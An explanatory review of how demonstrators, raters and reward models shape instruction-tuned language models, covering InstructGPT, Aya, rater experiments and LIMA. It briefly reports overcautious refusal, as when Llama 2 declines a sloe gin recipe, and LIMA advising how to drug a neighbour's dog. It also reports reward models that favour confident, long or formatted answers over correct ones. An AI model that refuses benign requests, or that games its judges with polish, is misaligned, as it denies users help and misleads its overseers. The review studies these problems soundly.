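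One rule did work against small corrections. To keep out near-duplicates, the organisers released an edited pair only if at least five characters had changed. Correcting a four-digit year changes at most four, so if an editor fixed only the year in another volunteer's answer, the organisers would have left out the correction and kept the original. They would have accepted an edit that added a sentence but left the year wrong. The rule probably affected few pairs, but it shows how a project can unintentionally favour length over accuracy.

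### InstructGPT's contractors

Most people who write demonstrations commercially do it for pay, unlike Aya's volunteers, who worked for recognition. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes in detail the roughly 40 contractors OpenAI hired for InstructGPT through Scale AI and Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. These contractors both wrote the demonstrations and rated the model's answers.

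Candidates first had to flag sensitive text and rank model answers, and OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement with its own researchers on each task. Candidates also wrote trial demonstrations, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7. These were all replies to sensitive prompts, which take some nuance to answer well. Candidates also said which topics or cultural groups they could identify sensitive speech about. This process would select people who were tactful and shared the researchers' idea of a good answer. It did not separately test whether candidates looked things up.

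The contractors' demonstrations became 12,725 training examples. The contractors wrote the prompts for 11,295 of these, and customers submitted the other 1,430. There were fewer separately written answers than examples, because the researchers made several examples from one instruction by varying the sample questions and answers that went with it.

Most of the demonstrations were short. The median answer was 18 tokens (about 14 words) on the contractors' own prompts and 39 tokens (about 30 words) on customers' prompts, where three quarters of the answers were no longer than 88 tokens. The invented 80-word bulleted answer about Oxford would have been longer than most of the demonstrations.

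The published answer lengths fit poorly with the idea that paid demonstrators write at length to impress whoever judges them. The tasks explain some of the brevity, since many prompts asked for a label, an extract or an answer from a supplied passage, and a label leaves little room for padding. But these writers had passed a graded writing test and worked for a company that gave them feedback, and they still didn't routinely write long answers. The published lengths don't show how often the answers used bullet points or hedges.

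### What OpenAI told its contractors to value

OpenAI told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data. For the final evaluations it reversed the order, because truthfulness and harmlessness were what the researchers "really care about". They kept helpfulness first in training because otherwise they would have had to decide when the model should refuse a request, which they left for later work. A contractor who followed the training instructions could therefore prefer a helpful answer with a mistake to a correct one that helped less.

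OpenAI published part of the final-evaluation instructions. Under them, being helpful includes writing clearly, avoiding "overly long or rambling answers" and not repeating information from the question. The instructions also discourage hedging when a question rests on a false premise. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should reject the premise and not say "It's not totally clear".

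The instructions allowed an exception to the rule that truth comes first. Raters were to prefer the more helpful answer if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful and not about a high-stakes matter such as medicine or law. Someone comparing the two Oxford answers might well apply this exception to the long, bulleted one. It looks much more helpful, the stakes are low, and a rater who hasn't looked up Henry II would think it at most slightly less truthful. The exception is sensible, but it depends on the rater knowing how untruthful an answer is.

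InstructGPT's faults didn't closely match the published instructions. It hedged too much, as in the cannonball answer, and sometimes listed several possibilities even when the context made one answer fairly clear. The researchers suspected an instruction that told contractors to reward "epistemic humility", meaning openness about the limits of one's knowledge. A project that asks for humility or thoroughness may get answers that only appear humble or thorough.

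This suspicion concerns raters and the reward model. The researchers noticed the problem after RLHF, so their observation is weak evidence of what the demonstrators had written. Counting unnecessary hedges in the SFT model's and the final model's answers to the same questions would show which training stage introduced most of them.

Raters also influenced the SFT model. The researchers trained it for 16 passes through the demonstrations. After the first pass, it got worse at predicting demonstrations it hadn't seen, but with further training people liked its answers more and the reward model scored them higher. OpenAI used the reward model's score to choose which version to keep, so approval affected both that choice and the length of training, even though the SFT loss has no term for it.

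### Other collections of human answers

Other human-written datasets come from people in quite different positions. Singh and colleagues list several of them:

| Dataset | Who wrote the answers | Size or language |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Employees of the software company Databricks | About 15,000 examples in eight categories |
| OpenAssistant | More than 13,500 volunteers | Over 10,000 dialogues, about 43% in English |
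| Llama 2's training examples | Annotators working for Meta | About 90% in English |
| Aya | Volunteers fluent in each language | 204,114 pairs, about 2% in English |

Comparing average answer lengths across projects would be a poor way to judge the effect of reviewers. Dolly's writers worked for the company that wanted the data, and Aya's had a leaderboard, but the projects also differed in their prompts, instructions and languages. OpenAI measured length in tokens, while Aya's organisers used characters. A fair comparison would need the same prompts in the same language, with only the reviewing changed.

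Aya's answers are much longer on average than those in xP3, which researchers built by fitting templates to older language-processing datasets. Many of those older tasks call for a brief answer, so the gap mostly reflects the difference in tasks. Lambert's small model learned to be concise from the examples in No Robots, which is further evidence that people don't always write long answers when asked for training data.

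### What journalists and leaked documents add

For more recent commercial projects, much of the public evidence comes from journalists and leaked documents. Most of it concerns raters rather than demonstrators, who write the example answers. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 long interviews with contractors for Outlier and its competitors. Nearly all of them worked on training language models, and the tasks it mentions include writing prompts, judging outputs and identifying inappropriate responses.

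Time limits are the best-documented source of pressure. The rater whose limit fell from 30 minutes to 15 worked for GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, and the tighter deadlines began about six months after she joined. In the Guardian report that Casilli reproduces, ten of Google's AI trainers said they had grown disillusioned with the job. They complained of isolation, shrinking deadlines and a product they felt was unsafe.

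Some workers had far less time than that. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* cites a Bloomberg report that people who assessed Bard, Google's chatbot before Gemini, sometimes had as little as three minutes. In one task they received a user's question, the chatbot's answer, and several AI-written sentences with their sources. Google warned in its own document that the AI-written material might misrepresent the evidence or go beyond it. An adult reads roughly 240 words a minute, so a rater with three minutes and a 500-word answer would have about one minute left to check the sources and reach a verdict. A rater with 15 minutes and two such answers would have about 11 minutes left, which is enough to look up a few claims.

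An Appen contractor who worked on Bard wrote to the US Congress in May 2023 to complain that the pace of work would make the chatbot "faulty" and "dangerous", according to Slashdot. This was a prediction by a worker with a grievance, but he was in a good position to know what the deadlines left no time for.

Reviewers also need to understand what they are judging. According to Android Authority, TechCrunch reported that Google's contractors had previously told Gemini reviewers to skip any prompt that required expertise they lacked, such as coding or mathematics. OpenAI generally gave InstructGPT's raters the same instruction. In the half-hour model of a demonstrator's work, this rule raises *v* because the remaining reviewers are more likely to notice an error. If a project drops the rule, more answers go to reviewers who can assess little besides the presentation.

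Many of these workers are well educated. WIRED, as quoted by Slashdot, reported that GlobalLogic's "super raters" needed a master's degree or a PhD and were typically writers, teachers and creative professionals. They should be better than most people at spotting a weak argument or a clumsy sentence, but a literature graduate with 15 minutes is still at a disadvantage on a question about kidney function. WIRED also saw internal documents suggesting that GlobalLogic was using the raters' work to train an automatic rater. If so, the automatic rater could learn any preference they developed under time pressure and keep applying it after their contracts ended.

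Clients sometimes specify the tone they want. Business Insider found that Scale AI had left project files for Google, Meta and xAI in documents that anyone with the link could open, and it reviewed 85 of them. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* says that at least seven were confidential Google manuals that described Bard's weaknesses, such as trouble with complex questions, and told contractors how to deal with them. Meta's files included standards for expressiveness and labelled clips for training a chatbot's speech. Although these standards cover speech rather than text, they show that a company may put in writing how it wants a model to express itself, so a model may sound warm and eager because someone asked for that.

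Pay and job security vary. Most of Eliza Partika's Outlier projects paid $17 to $20 an hour, and she told Nieman Lab that she valued being able to work whenever she could. In *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours, chaotic scheduling*, Bitter (2026) reported for Business Insider that contractors described high pay, chaotic schedules and unexplained dismissals.

The theory assumes that workers know roughly what reviewers notice, but workers can't learn this properly when colleagues are dismissed without explanation. They might add more of whatever looks diligent, to be safe, or they might give up guessing and write as they always have. The reports don't show which is more common.

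### Why demonstrators write as they do

These records contain no direct evidence of demonstrators' motives. OpenAI surveyed its InstructGPT contractors, and 19 replied. All 19 agreed that the instructions were clear, 17 thought the pay was fair and 18 found the work enjoyable. OpenAI also asked whether the task was repetitive and whether they were glad to have done it. It didn't ask how they divided their time between writing and checking, or whether they had ever removed a hedge because they expected a reviewer to dislike it.

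These replies don't sound like those of people who felt forced to cut corners. But the survey was voluntary, and contractors who had left or were unhappy may not have answered. It also covered a small team that could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room, a very different situation from that of a freelancer on a large platform.

Aya's leaderboard shows what the organisers rewarded, but it doesn't reveal the volunteers' motives. The person who added Salvador's history may have hoped for a good rating, but could equally have written the same text out of pride in the city, since Aya invited people to contribute material about their own culture, or because they had learned at school that a proper answer is a full paragraph.

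Logs of what demonstrators do while they write would help more than another survey. A project could record how many minutes each person spends searching for sources, and which sentences they add or delete after a reviewer's comment. If hedges tended to disappear right after a low score for sounding unsure, that would be good evidence that the pressure to look helpful changes what people write.

### Chatbot text in "human" data

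Some supposedly human answers may come from a chatbot. Under Aya's guidelines, volunteers were not supposed to use other language models to generate new prompts or answers, but a ban like this is hard to enforce. It is also tempting to break, because a pasted answer takes seconds, earns the same two points as one that took half an hour, and is usually fluent and tidy enough to please a reviewer who looks mainly at presentation.

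Pasting could change a dataset's average style even if most people obey the rule. Suppose one answer in ten comes from a chatbot and is four times as long as the rest. The average length then rises by 30%, even though people's own answers are no longer than before. This could explain some of the lengthening in Aya, because ChatGPT was already available to its volunteers. InstructGPT's contractors finished their work before ChatGPT existed, so their short answers are probably a better record of how people wrote without it. In newer collections, a bulleted answer with a cheerful opening may simply have been pasted from a chatbot.

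## Experiments on raters: do confident, long and formatted answers win?

Demonstrators gain by sounding sure or writing at length only if the people judging their answers reward it. Aya's records don't let us separate the reviewers' taste from the project's guidelines. Experimenters can isolate raters' taste more easily by choosing how answers differ and seeing which ones raters score higher.

### What goes into an overall score

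Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, began by asking what a single quality score captures. They listed ten errors a chatbot's answer might contain. An answer can be harmful, ungrammatical, repetitive, off topic, false or in the wrong format. It can also refuse a reasonable request, contradict itself, misstate something in the prompt (which they call inconsistency) or go beyond what a chatbot can do, for example by offering to make a phone call.

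One group of crowdworkers marked each error as present or absent in 900 answers. A different group gave the same answers an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The answers came from four models and from existing human-written texts. The tasks were summarising news articles, describing products and explaining how to do something.

The researchers then used a Lasso regression, which sets the weights of weak predictors to zero, to estimate how much each error lowered the overall score. Six of the ten errors kept a nonzero weight. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered it much less. The other four errors appeared in under 1% of answers, so their effect would have been hard to detect.

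Raters may have cared little about factual errors, or they may not have noticed them. Judging by their pay, they had little time to look. Crowdworkers got 60p for checking a pair of answers for errors, and median pay came to over £13 an hour, so a typical worker took under three minutes per pair. In that time they were supposed to read the prompt, which was sometimes a whole news article, and check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Those who gave overall scores got 30p per pair and typically took less than a minute and a half.

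The regression may also understate how much raters care about truth. It relies on the first group's marks, and if those marks are often wrong, the estimated effect shrinks towards zero. Crowdworkers agreed less about factual errors than about any other kind (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, against 0.94 for refusals). They also seemed to confuse falsehood with irrelevance. The researchers sometimes showed an answer to a different prompt as an attention check, and crowdworkers marked these answers as false more often, even though being off-topic doesn't make an answer false.

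### Confident answers and missed errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues added hidden instructions to the prompts, telling the model to sound cautious, as if it didn't know the topic; to sound authoritative and persuasive; to use simple language; or to use complex language. Some prompts had no added instruction. The four earlier models and Llama 2 13B Chat produced 1,500 answers. Separate groups of crowdworkers gave overall scores, checked for seven of the ten error types, and rated how assertive and complex each answer was.

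An instruction to sound sure might change how many mistakes a model really makes. The three researchers therefore checked 300 of the answers themselves. Leaving out refusals, these are the shares of answers in which each group found a factual error:

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
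| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The researchers found errors in about twice as many assertive answers as cautious ones, but crowdworkers found them in more than three times as many cautious answers as assertive ones. Compared with the researchers, crowdworkers marked errors in more than half as many cautious answers but only about a tenth as many assertive ones. The pattern for inconsistency was similar. Complex language made little difference to how many errors crowdworkers marked.

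If only one error in ten were caught, demonstrators would have a strong reason not to hedge. The demonstrator who was 70% sure of a date would lose an average of just 0.3 points by stating it flatly, but would still lose 1 by hedging.

Lack of time for fact-checking may not be the whole explanation. The researchers found repetition in 10.5% of the assertive answers and crowdworkers in only 1.2%, though nobody needs a search engine to notice that an answer repeats itself. An assertive tone may make people read less critically in general. (The researchers' figure corresponds to about six answers, so this is only a hint.)

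### Reasons for caution about the tone experiment

The researchers knew what they were testing and could probably guess the hidden instruction from an answer's tone. If they looked harder for errors in assertive answers, that would have widened the gap. They acknowledged that their ratings weren't strictly unbiased. But their bias can't explain why the rate at which crowdworkers flagged errors fell from 4.3% to 2.2% when the model sounded more confident. More accurate answers could explain that drop, though the researchers' checks suggest the answers became less accurate.

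The researchers also checked only a small number of answers. Their percentages fit 14 false answers out of 57 in the assertive group and 6 out of 48 in the cautious group, so it is uncertain whether assertive answers contain more errors. It is much clearer that crowdworkers missed most of the errors. Four crowdworkers normally judged each answer, and the researchers used the majority verdict, so one careful person who found a mistake could be outvoted. A project that followed up every warning would catch more.

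Refusals complicate the comparison too. Models refused 24% of the time when told to be cautious, against 3.5% with no added instruction. The researchers left refusals out of the error comparison and reached similar conclusions when they included them. Even so, the models told to be cautious may have answered easier questions. Their answers also tended to be shorter, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

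Overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. If the relationships are linear, assertiveness accounts for about 46% of the variation in quality scores and complexity for about 28%, though the two overlap. The correlations don't show which way the effect runs. Raters may reward a confident tone, or a good answer may sound confident because it is good. The wording of the question makes the second explanation more plausible, because raters were asked how "assertive and persuasive" the response was, and a correct, complete answer is usually persuasive. If refusals were still in the data, they could also have inflated the correlation with assertiveness, since raters dislike them and they rarely sound assertive.

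The hidden instructions give better evidence about cause, because the researchers chose them. Answers written under the assertive instruction scored only slightly higher than those with no instruction, and answers written under the cautious one scored lowest. But the cautious instruction changed the content as well as the tone. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model given the cautious instruction said it didn't know much about that, described ordinary gin instead and suggested asking a friend. Under the assertive instruction it gave a recipe, which anyone who wanted sloe gin would have good reason to prefer.

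So the experiment is fairly good evidence that a confident tone hides errors, but weaker evidence that raters reward confidence for its own sake. It didn't test a well-placed hedge like the one in the short Oxford answer, which is very different from pretended ignorance.

Hosking and colleagues also compared the models with one another. At a given level of quality, Llama 2 sounded the most assertive and Cohere's Command 52B the least. Meta had trained Llama 2 with RLHF on the model's own fresh answers, while Cohere had fine-tuned Command on preference scores, so the researchers suggested that RLHF might raise assertiveness faster than quality. They rightly called this preliminary, because the models also differed in size, base model and training data. Llama 2 wasn't always assertive. With no hidden instruction, it answered the sloe gin question with a warning that home production might be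 illegal and gave no recipe.

### Changing the length or layout alone

People seem to like longer answers, but only up to a point. In the same experiments, quality scores rose with length until the answers became repetitive. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, found a similar pattern in nearly 50,000 human choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. The winning answers averaged 192 words, compared with 160 for the losing ones, and had more bold text, lists and exclamation marks. But stronger models may also write longer, tidier answers, so users may have been choosing the stronger model rather than the length or formatting.

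Zhang and colleagues took answers that contained a formatting feature, such as bold text or a list, and made a second version of each without that feature, leaving the rest unchanged. They made 200 pairs for each feature. A judge that ignored formatting would pick each version about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's model, picked the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with a list about 76% of the time. Across six openly available models that score answers, the rates ranged from 37.5% to 99% for bold text and from 50% to 94% for lists. No people judged these pairs, so the results are evidence about automatic judges only.

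Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, showed both people and models pairs of answers meant to differ in only one feature. To vary length, they asked GPT-4o to lengthen an answer without changing anything else, then to shorten the result. Comparing these two rewrites was fairer than comparing one with the original, because both carried traces of GPT-4o's phrasing. They made 100 pairs for length and 100 for structure, such as list formatting. Three crowdworkers judged each pair, and the researchers used the majority preference.

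People chose the longer version 33.7% of the time, while four reward models trained on a public collection of preference data chose it 60.1% of the time on average. People and reward models agreed on structure, and the reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time.

This counts against the idea that raters reward needless length. When the content stays roughly the same, people seem to notice the padding and dislike it. The Arena users may have been responding to the content of the extra words. The case is stronger for needless formatting, because people chose lists even though the lists were meant to add nothing.

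Neither result is conclusive. The 33.7% is consistent with 30 out of 89 pairs on which the raters reached a verdict, and they agreed less about length than about any other feature. Rewriting an answer to make it longer could also make it clumsy. In one published example, a plain sentence about exercise becomes one about "muscular fortification through resistance training". Raters may have rejected the pompous writing rather than the length, and a skilled demonstrator could pad an answer more gracefully. For the structure pairs, the instruction printed in the appendix for removing structure is to remove flattering language. That is probably a copying error, but if the researchers used that instruction, the pairs may have differed in more than layout.

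The raters also had better working conditions than many annotators do. Each got a dollar for judging one pair in three to four minutes, had to explain the choice in writing, and knew that the researchers wouldn't accept careless work. The questions were only one sentence long. A rater judging a 500-word answer under a deadline might well be easier to impress.

### Retraining the scorer

A reward model can exaggerate a small preference in its data. Zhang and colleagues trained one on data from which they had removed every answer with a list, and it chose lists 51% of the time, close to chance. Adding pairs in which the version with a list won, equal to 0.7% of the data, raised that to 77.5%. For bold text, the same proportion raised it from 57.5% to 88%. If annotators' taste influences even a few hundred choices, the reward model can develop a strong bias.

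Zhang and colleagues also removed a reward model's preference for bold text and lists almost entirely. They trained the model to give two scores, one for quality and one for formatting, and penalised any correlation between the quality score and the number of bold words or list items. An uncorrected model chose bold text 89% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. The correction lowered these figures to 50.5% and 53%, while accuracy on a standard test stayed about the same or improved. Deleting the training pairs that contained bold text or lists also removed the preference, but it discarded 57% of the data and made the model less accurate.

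Bharadwaj and colleagues trained their reward models further on examples in which the padded, list-formatted or jargon-filled answer always lost. The correction was smaller:

| Feature | Change in how often reward models chose it | Change in how often they disagreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 15.2 points lower (0.7 to 29.7 lower) | 3.4 points lower (17.8 lower to 11.0 higher) |
| Structure | 10.0 points lower (20.2 lower to 0.2 higher) | 4.7 points higher (5.4 lower to 14.9 higher) |

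The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. The retrained models chose long answers less often, but they may not have got much better at telling which long answers people would reject. Their agreement with people about structure may have got worse, which makes sense if people want lists. Zhang and colleagues aimed for a judge with no preference about layout, whereas Bharadwaj and colleagues compared their models with human choices. Whether a developer should aim for neutrality or for agreement with people depends on whether the human preference for lists is itself a mistake.

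Having raters check for errors first can also help correct their judgments. When Hosking and colleagues asked the people who had checked for errors to give an overall score as well, those scores tracked the errors more closely than scores from people who had seen no checklist. The checks take little effort to add, but they can't help with errors that raters fail to find.

### When more words contain more substance

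Longer answers sometimes win because they are better. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes a set of answers deliberately written at different levels of quality. A rater who always chose the longer answer would have picked the better one 99.3% of the time. The human raters picked the better one 66.9% of the time, so they can't have been relying on length alone.

The researchers then reversed the lengths by pairing the excellent answers with new, longer versions of the weaker ones, and asked 12 of the original raters to judge again. They warned that even this test can't show whether raters prefer length or quality, because the extra words may contain useful analysis and rewriting may change more than the length. Bharadwaj and colleagues avoided part of this problem by asking for no new content, but that makes their pairs less realistic, because a demonstrator who writes more usually adds something.

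The same ambiguity affects evidence about model judges. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares medical answers to the same question, ranked by the same judge. On one set of questions, doubling an answer's length went with a rise of 1.31 places in the ranking, after controlling for which model wrote it. Some of that rise could be deserved, because a longer medical answer may mention a side effect that the shorter one omits.

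Structure can also convey information. A list shows at a glance that there are five causes and lets a reader go straight to the third. The people who chose structured answers may have found them easier to use. Preferring structure for that reason would be reasonable for a set of instructions, but not for the Oxford question.

### Specialist raters

Better-qualified raters with more time might be less swayed by polish. Hosking and colleagues suggested using trained and properly rewarded raters, and their checks show that careful readers can find errors in assertive answers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent collection that comes closer to that advice, with over 40,000 comparisons that the chip company NVIDIA gathered from more than 6,400 people. Raters of science and mathematics answers needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed experience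 as software engineers. The project encouraged all raters to check claims with a search engine and banned them from using chatbots.

The guidelines are well suited to catching the long Oxford answer. Under them, raters put overall helpfulness first, then correctness and completeness, then clarity, which includes formatting. When a question has no definite answer, raters should generally prefer the response that addresses the uncertainty. At least three people judged each pair, gave reasons, and chose a rating from "slightly better" to "much better". The project kept the three judgements that agreed most, which removes careless outliers but leaves any preference that most raters share.

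Even so, length easily swayed a reward model trained on the English part of this data. Wang and colleagues tested it on pairs in which one answer was right and the other contained a planted error, sometimes a single wrong word. It scored the right answer higher 84.6% of the time when both were concise, but only 59.8% when the wrong answer was longer. Adding headings, bold text and lists to the longer wrong answer lowered this to 54.9%, not far above chance. The accuracy of a model trained on the multilingual part fell only from 84.7% to 76.7%. The raters for that part had to be fluent in the language rather than hold a degree, but they also worked for a different company and judged different prompts.

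The English data allow a closer comparison, because the same company recruited raters for general questions and for science. The models trained on each group's choices were both right about 90% of the time when the correct answer was longer or more formatted. When the wrong answer was longer or more formatted, accuracy fell to 67.5% for the model trained on general raters' choices and 70.1% for the one trained on science graduates' choices. The model trained on engineers' choices about code fell from 94% to 52%. The project had asked those engineers to value comments and coding style, and good comments make code longer, so the model may have generalised badly from sensible choices.

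These figures describe reward models, which can exaggerate what they learn, so they don't show that the specialists themselves were fooled. Because no ordinary crowdworkers judged the same pairs, the data can't show how much expertise or higher pay helps. It does suggest that hiring specialists isn't enough to stop a reward model from favouring polished answers.

All these raters judged answers written by models, apart from some human-written texts in the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues. No demonstrator saw the scores or lost work because of them, so the experiments show what judges reward but don't show what demonstrators wrote in response. Demonstrators may also misread their judges. A demonstrator who believes that reviewers prefer long answers may pad every one, even if the reviewers would have preferred the short version, as the crowdworkers who compared the rewritten pairs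 did.

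## Fine-tuning on a thousand examples: LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

Reviewers' preference for polished writing affects users only if models copy what demonstrators write. The superficial alignment hypothesis predicts that models pick up style from very few examples and learn little else from them. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the hypothesis and tested it by fine-tuning a large base model on 1,000 demonstrations.

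### Three claims in one hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues' superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining". Alignment, their word for later training such as SFT and RLHF, then "teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can continue any of the kinds of text it was trained on, including forum arguments, recipes, exam papers and patient explanations. If the hypothesis is right, later training mainly gets it to produce the patient explanations. Zhou and colleagues add that if alignment is mostly about style, a fairly small set of examples should be enough.

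This gives three claims that could fail separately:

- **Knowledge:** what a model knows comes almost entirely from pretraining.
- **Format:** later training mostly teaches a way of answering, and adds few new abilities.
- **Small data:** a small number of examples is enough.

Evidence for the small-data claim is only weak evidence for the other two. A model might learn a simple new skill from a few examples, or need thousands to bring out an ability it already has. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that the original definition of the hypothesis does not specify what "knowledge" or "capabilities" mean, so critics and supporters can end up testing different things.

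### Where the thousand examples came from

The base model was LLaMA 65B, from Meta, and the fine-tuned version is called LIMA, for "Less Is More for Alignment". The demonstrations came from these sources:

| Source | Examples | Average answer, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other topics | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 |
| Reddit's WritingPrompts | 150 | 274 |
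| Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks | 50 | 92 |
| The researchers themselves | 200 | 334 |

The answers in LIMA's training set average about 685 tokens, or roughly 500 words, which is far longer than most of InstructGPT's demonstrations. The wikiHow articles make up a fifth of the examples but about half of the answer tokens, so much of LIMA's training text was how-to articles with headings and lists.

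The researchers wanted varied prompts but a single style of answer, that of a helpful AI assistant. They took top-rated answers with a score of at least 10 from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They dropped any that had fewer than 1,200 characters or more than 4,096, used the first person, or referred to other answers. They kept lists and blocks of code but removed links, images and other HTML, which presumably included bold type. Both invented Oxford answers would have been too short to qualify. They also changed the usual opening of wikiHow articles, "This article", to "The following answer".

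The LIMA researchers wrote 200 answers themselves in a uniform tone, and many begin by acknowledging the question. Early trials suggested that this consistent format improved the model, perhaps because the opening words help it work towards an answer. One prompt asks for "an interesting fact about geography", and the answer offers "some interesting facts" and gives at least three, in long bullet points. Another answer reassures a student who is nervous about a first conference, with a list of tips and the promise of "a big smile".

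The Stack Exchange answers had won votes from readers, many of whom probably knew the subject and could take their time. The researchers chose the style of the other answers because they thought it suited an assistant. Nobody wrote any of these answers for a hurried, paid reviewer, so demonstrations can be long, formatted and cheerful without the pressure that annotators face.

The researchers also used human judgement after the data were ready. As with InstructGPT, further training made the model worse at predicting text it hadn't seen but raised the ratings of its answers. The researchers therefore chose a version by hand from between the 5th and 10th passes through the data, using 50 prompts they had set aside.

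### What LIMA could do

The researchers tested LIMA on 300 new prompts, 230 written by a second group of the researchers and 70 taken from Reddit. Crowdworkers saw LIMA's answer next to another model's and chose the better one, or said that neither was significantly better. The other models' answers date from April 2023.

| Other model | LIMA's answer equal or preferred |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43% |
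| Claude | 46% |
| Bard | 58% |
| DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF | 65% |

These percentages include ties, so they overstate LIMA's performance. If raters called a fifth of the pairs ties and split the rest evenly, each model would be "equal or preferred" 60% of the time. So LIMA's 58% against Bard isn't a win, and Zhou and colleagues say that people typically preferred Bard. LIMA did beat DaVinci003. It also beat a copy of its base model trained on the 52,000 examples in Alpaca. That comparison is the most informative because both models had the same base and LIMA was trained on far fewer examples.

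The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's answers. They rated half as excellent and found that 6 failed to meet the prompt's requirements. On 20 prompts unlike anything in the training data, 45% of the answers were excellent and 20% failed. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, though its training data included only 13 examples of that kind. In one of the unsafe answers, to a user who wanted to slip something into a neighbour's dog's food, LIMA wrote that it had used Benadryl to quieten dogs before and explained how to give it.

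To find out which features of the data mattered, the researchers trained a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, on different sets of examples, and ChatGPT graded the model's answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. They tested diversity by comparing 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers with 2,000 wikiHow articles, whose prompts all ask how to do something, and the more varied Stack Exchange set gave better results. To test quality, they removed the filters from the Stack Exchange set, and the average grade fell by half a point. To test quantity, they increased the filtered set up to sixteenfold, and the grades stayed flat.

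LIMA's training data contained only single-turn conversations, and in 6 of 10 test conversations the model failed to follow the prompt within three exchanges. The researchers added 30 dialogues and repeated the fine-tuning from the start. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures dropped from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. In another trial, six examples with elaborate layouts were enough for the model to write a marketing plan under the headings a user had specified, though none of the training examples was a marketing plan.

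These quick gains support the format claim. The model could probably already continue a conversation and learned from the 30 dialogues when to do so, since 30 examples seem too few to teach it how conversation works.

### A test that rewards what it trained

The main weakness of LIMA's evaluation is that it mostly measured which answers people or models liked on open-ended prompts. Style affects those judgements, and the researchers had trained LIMA to produce a particular style.

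Under ChatGPT's grading instructions, a clear and complete answer that lacks detail gets a 3. A 4 requires additional information but allows some repetition, and a 6 requires headings, bullet points or numbered lists. None of the six score descriptions mentions accuracy. The short Oxford answer would probably get a 3, while the long one could get a 6 even though it names the wrong founder.

This makes the smaller experiments harder to interpret. The filtered Stack Exchange answers had at least 1,200 characters and the unfiltered ones could be any length, so the half-point difference may partly come from the grader giving detailed answers higher grades. The flat grades for larger datasets are ambiguous too. Once a model writes detailed, tidy answers, its grades have little room to rise on this scale, even if the substance is still improving. But formatting alone can't explain the grades, because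 the model trained on wikiHow's heavily formatted articles got lower grades than the one trained on Stack Exchange.

The study with crowdworkers has a milder form of the same weakness. The crowdworkers had to imagine needing help from a super-intelligent assistant, then say which answer was better. The published instructions didn't include checking facts. The two groups of researchers who wrote the training and test prompts had also been in contact beforehand. Of the 50 test prompts the researchers examined, 43 resembled a training example in format.

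Fluent writing can make a mistake hard to notice, as one published conversation shows. A user asked LIMA for a fictional eyewitness account of the first Moon landing. LIMA wrote that Buzz Aldrin stepped onto the Moon "at precisely 10:56 p.m." and that Neil Armstrong followed him, even though the same answer had already mentioned Armstrong's famous first step.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx tested whether such preferences track accuracy in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024). They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and other copies on 1,000 examples of a specific task, either school mathematics or multi-step questions, such as which government post the star of a certain film held. GPT-4o then compared the answers, using the wording from LIMA's study.

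| | Trained on LIMA's examples | Trained on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: correct answers | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| Mathematics: comparisons won | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multi-step questions: correct answers | 21% | 36% |
| Multi-step questions: comparisons won | 20% | 57% |

In mathematics, the model that was wrong far more often won nearly every comparison that had a winner. If GPT-4o saw the same answers that the researchers marked for accuracy, it must have preferred a wrong answer to a right one on at least 16% of the questions. (With ties, the win rates for mathematics add up to only 98.8%, so one of them may be a misprint, but no plausible correction would change the result.)

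The mathematics examples taught a clipped style, with a string of small questions and answers followed by a row of hash signs and the result. GPT-4o, which judged the answers, may have marked that style down when comparing it with a friendly explanation. On the multi-step questions it preferred the more accurate model, so preference isn't always misleading, and human judges might have noticed more of the wrong sums. Even so, LIMA's success in a preference test is weak evidence about its capability.

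### Choosing examples by length

Zhou and colleagues chose and wrote their examples carefully. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) used a much cruder method. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the 1,000 examples with the longest answers in Alpaca, a dataset whose answers came from an OpenAI model. GPT-4 then compared this model's answers with those of a copy fine-tuned on LIMA's examples. It preferred the Alpaca-trained model's answers 46.3% of the time and the LIMA-trained model's 28.3% of the time, and the rest were ties.

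GPT-3.5 Turbo had scored most of those long examples 3.5 out of 5, below the 4.5 that an earlier project had required for its training data. Yet a stronger model favorably rated the responses of a model trained on them.

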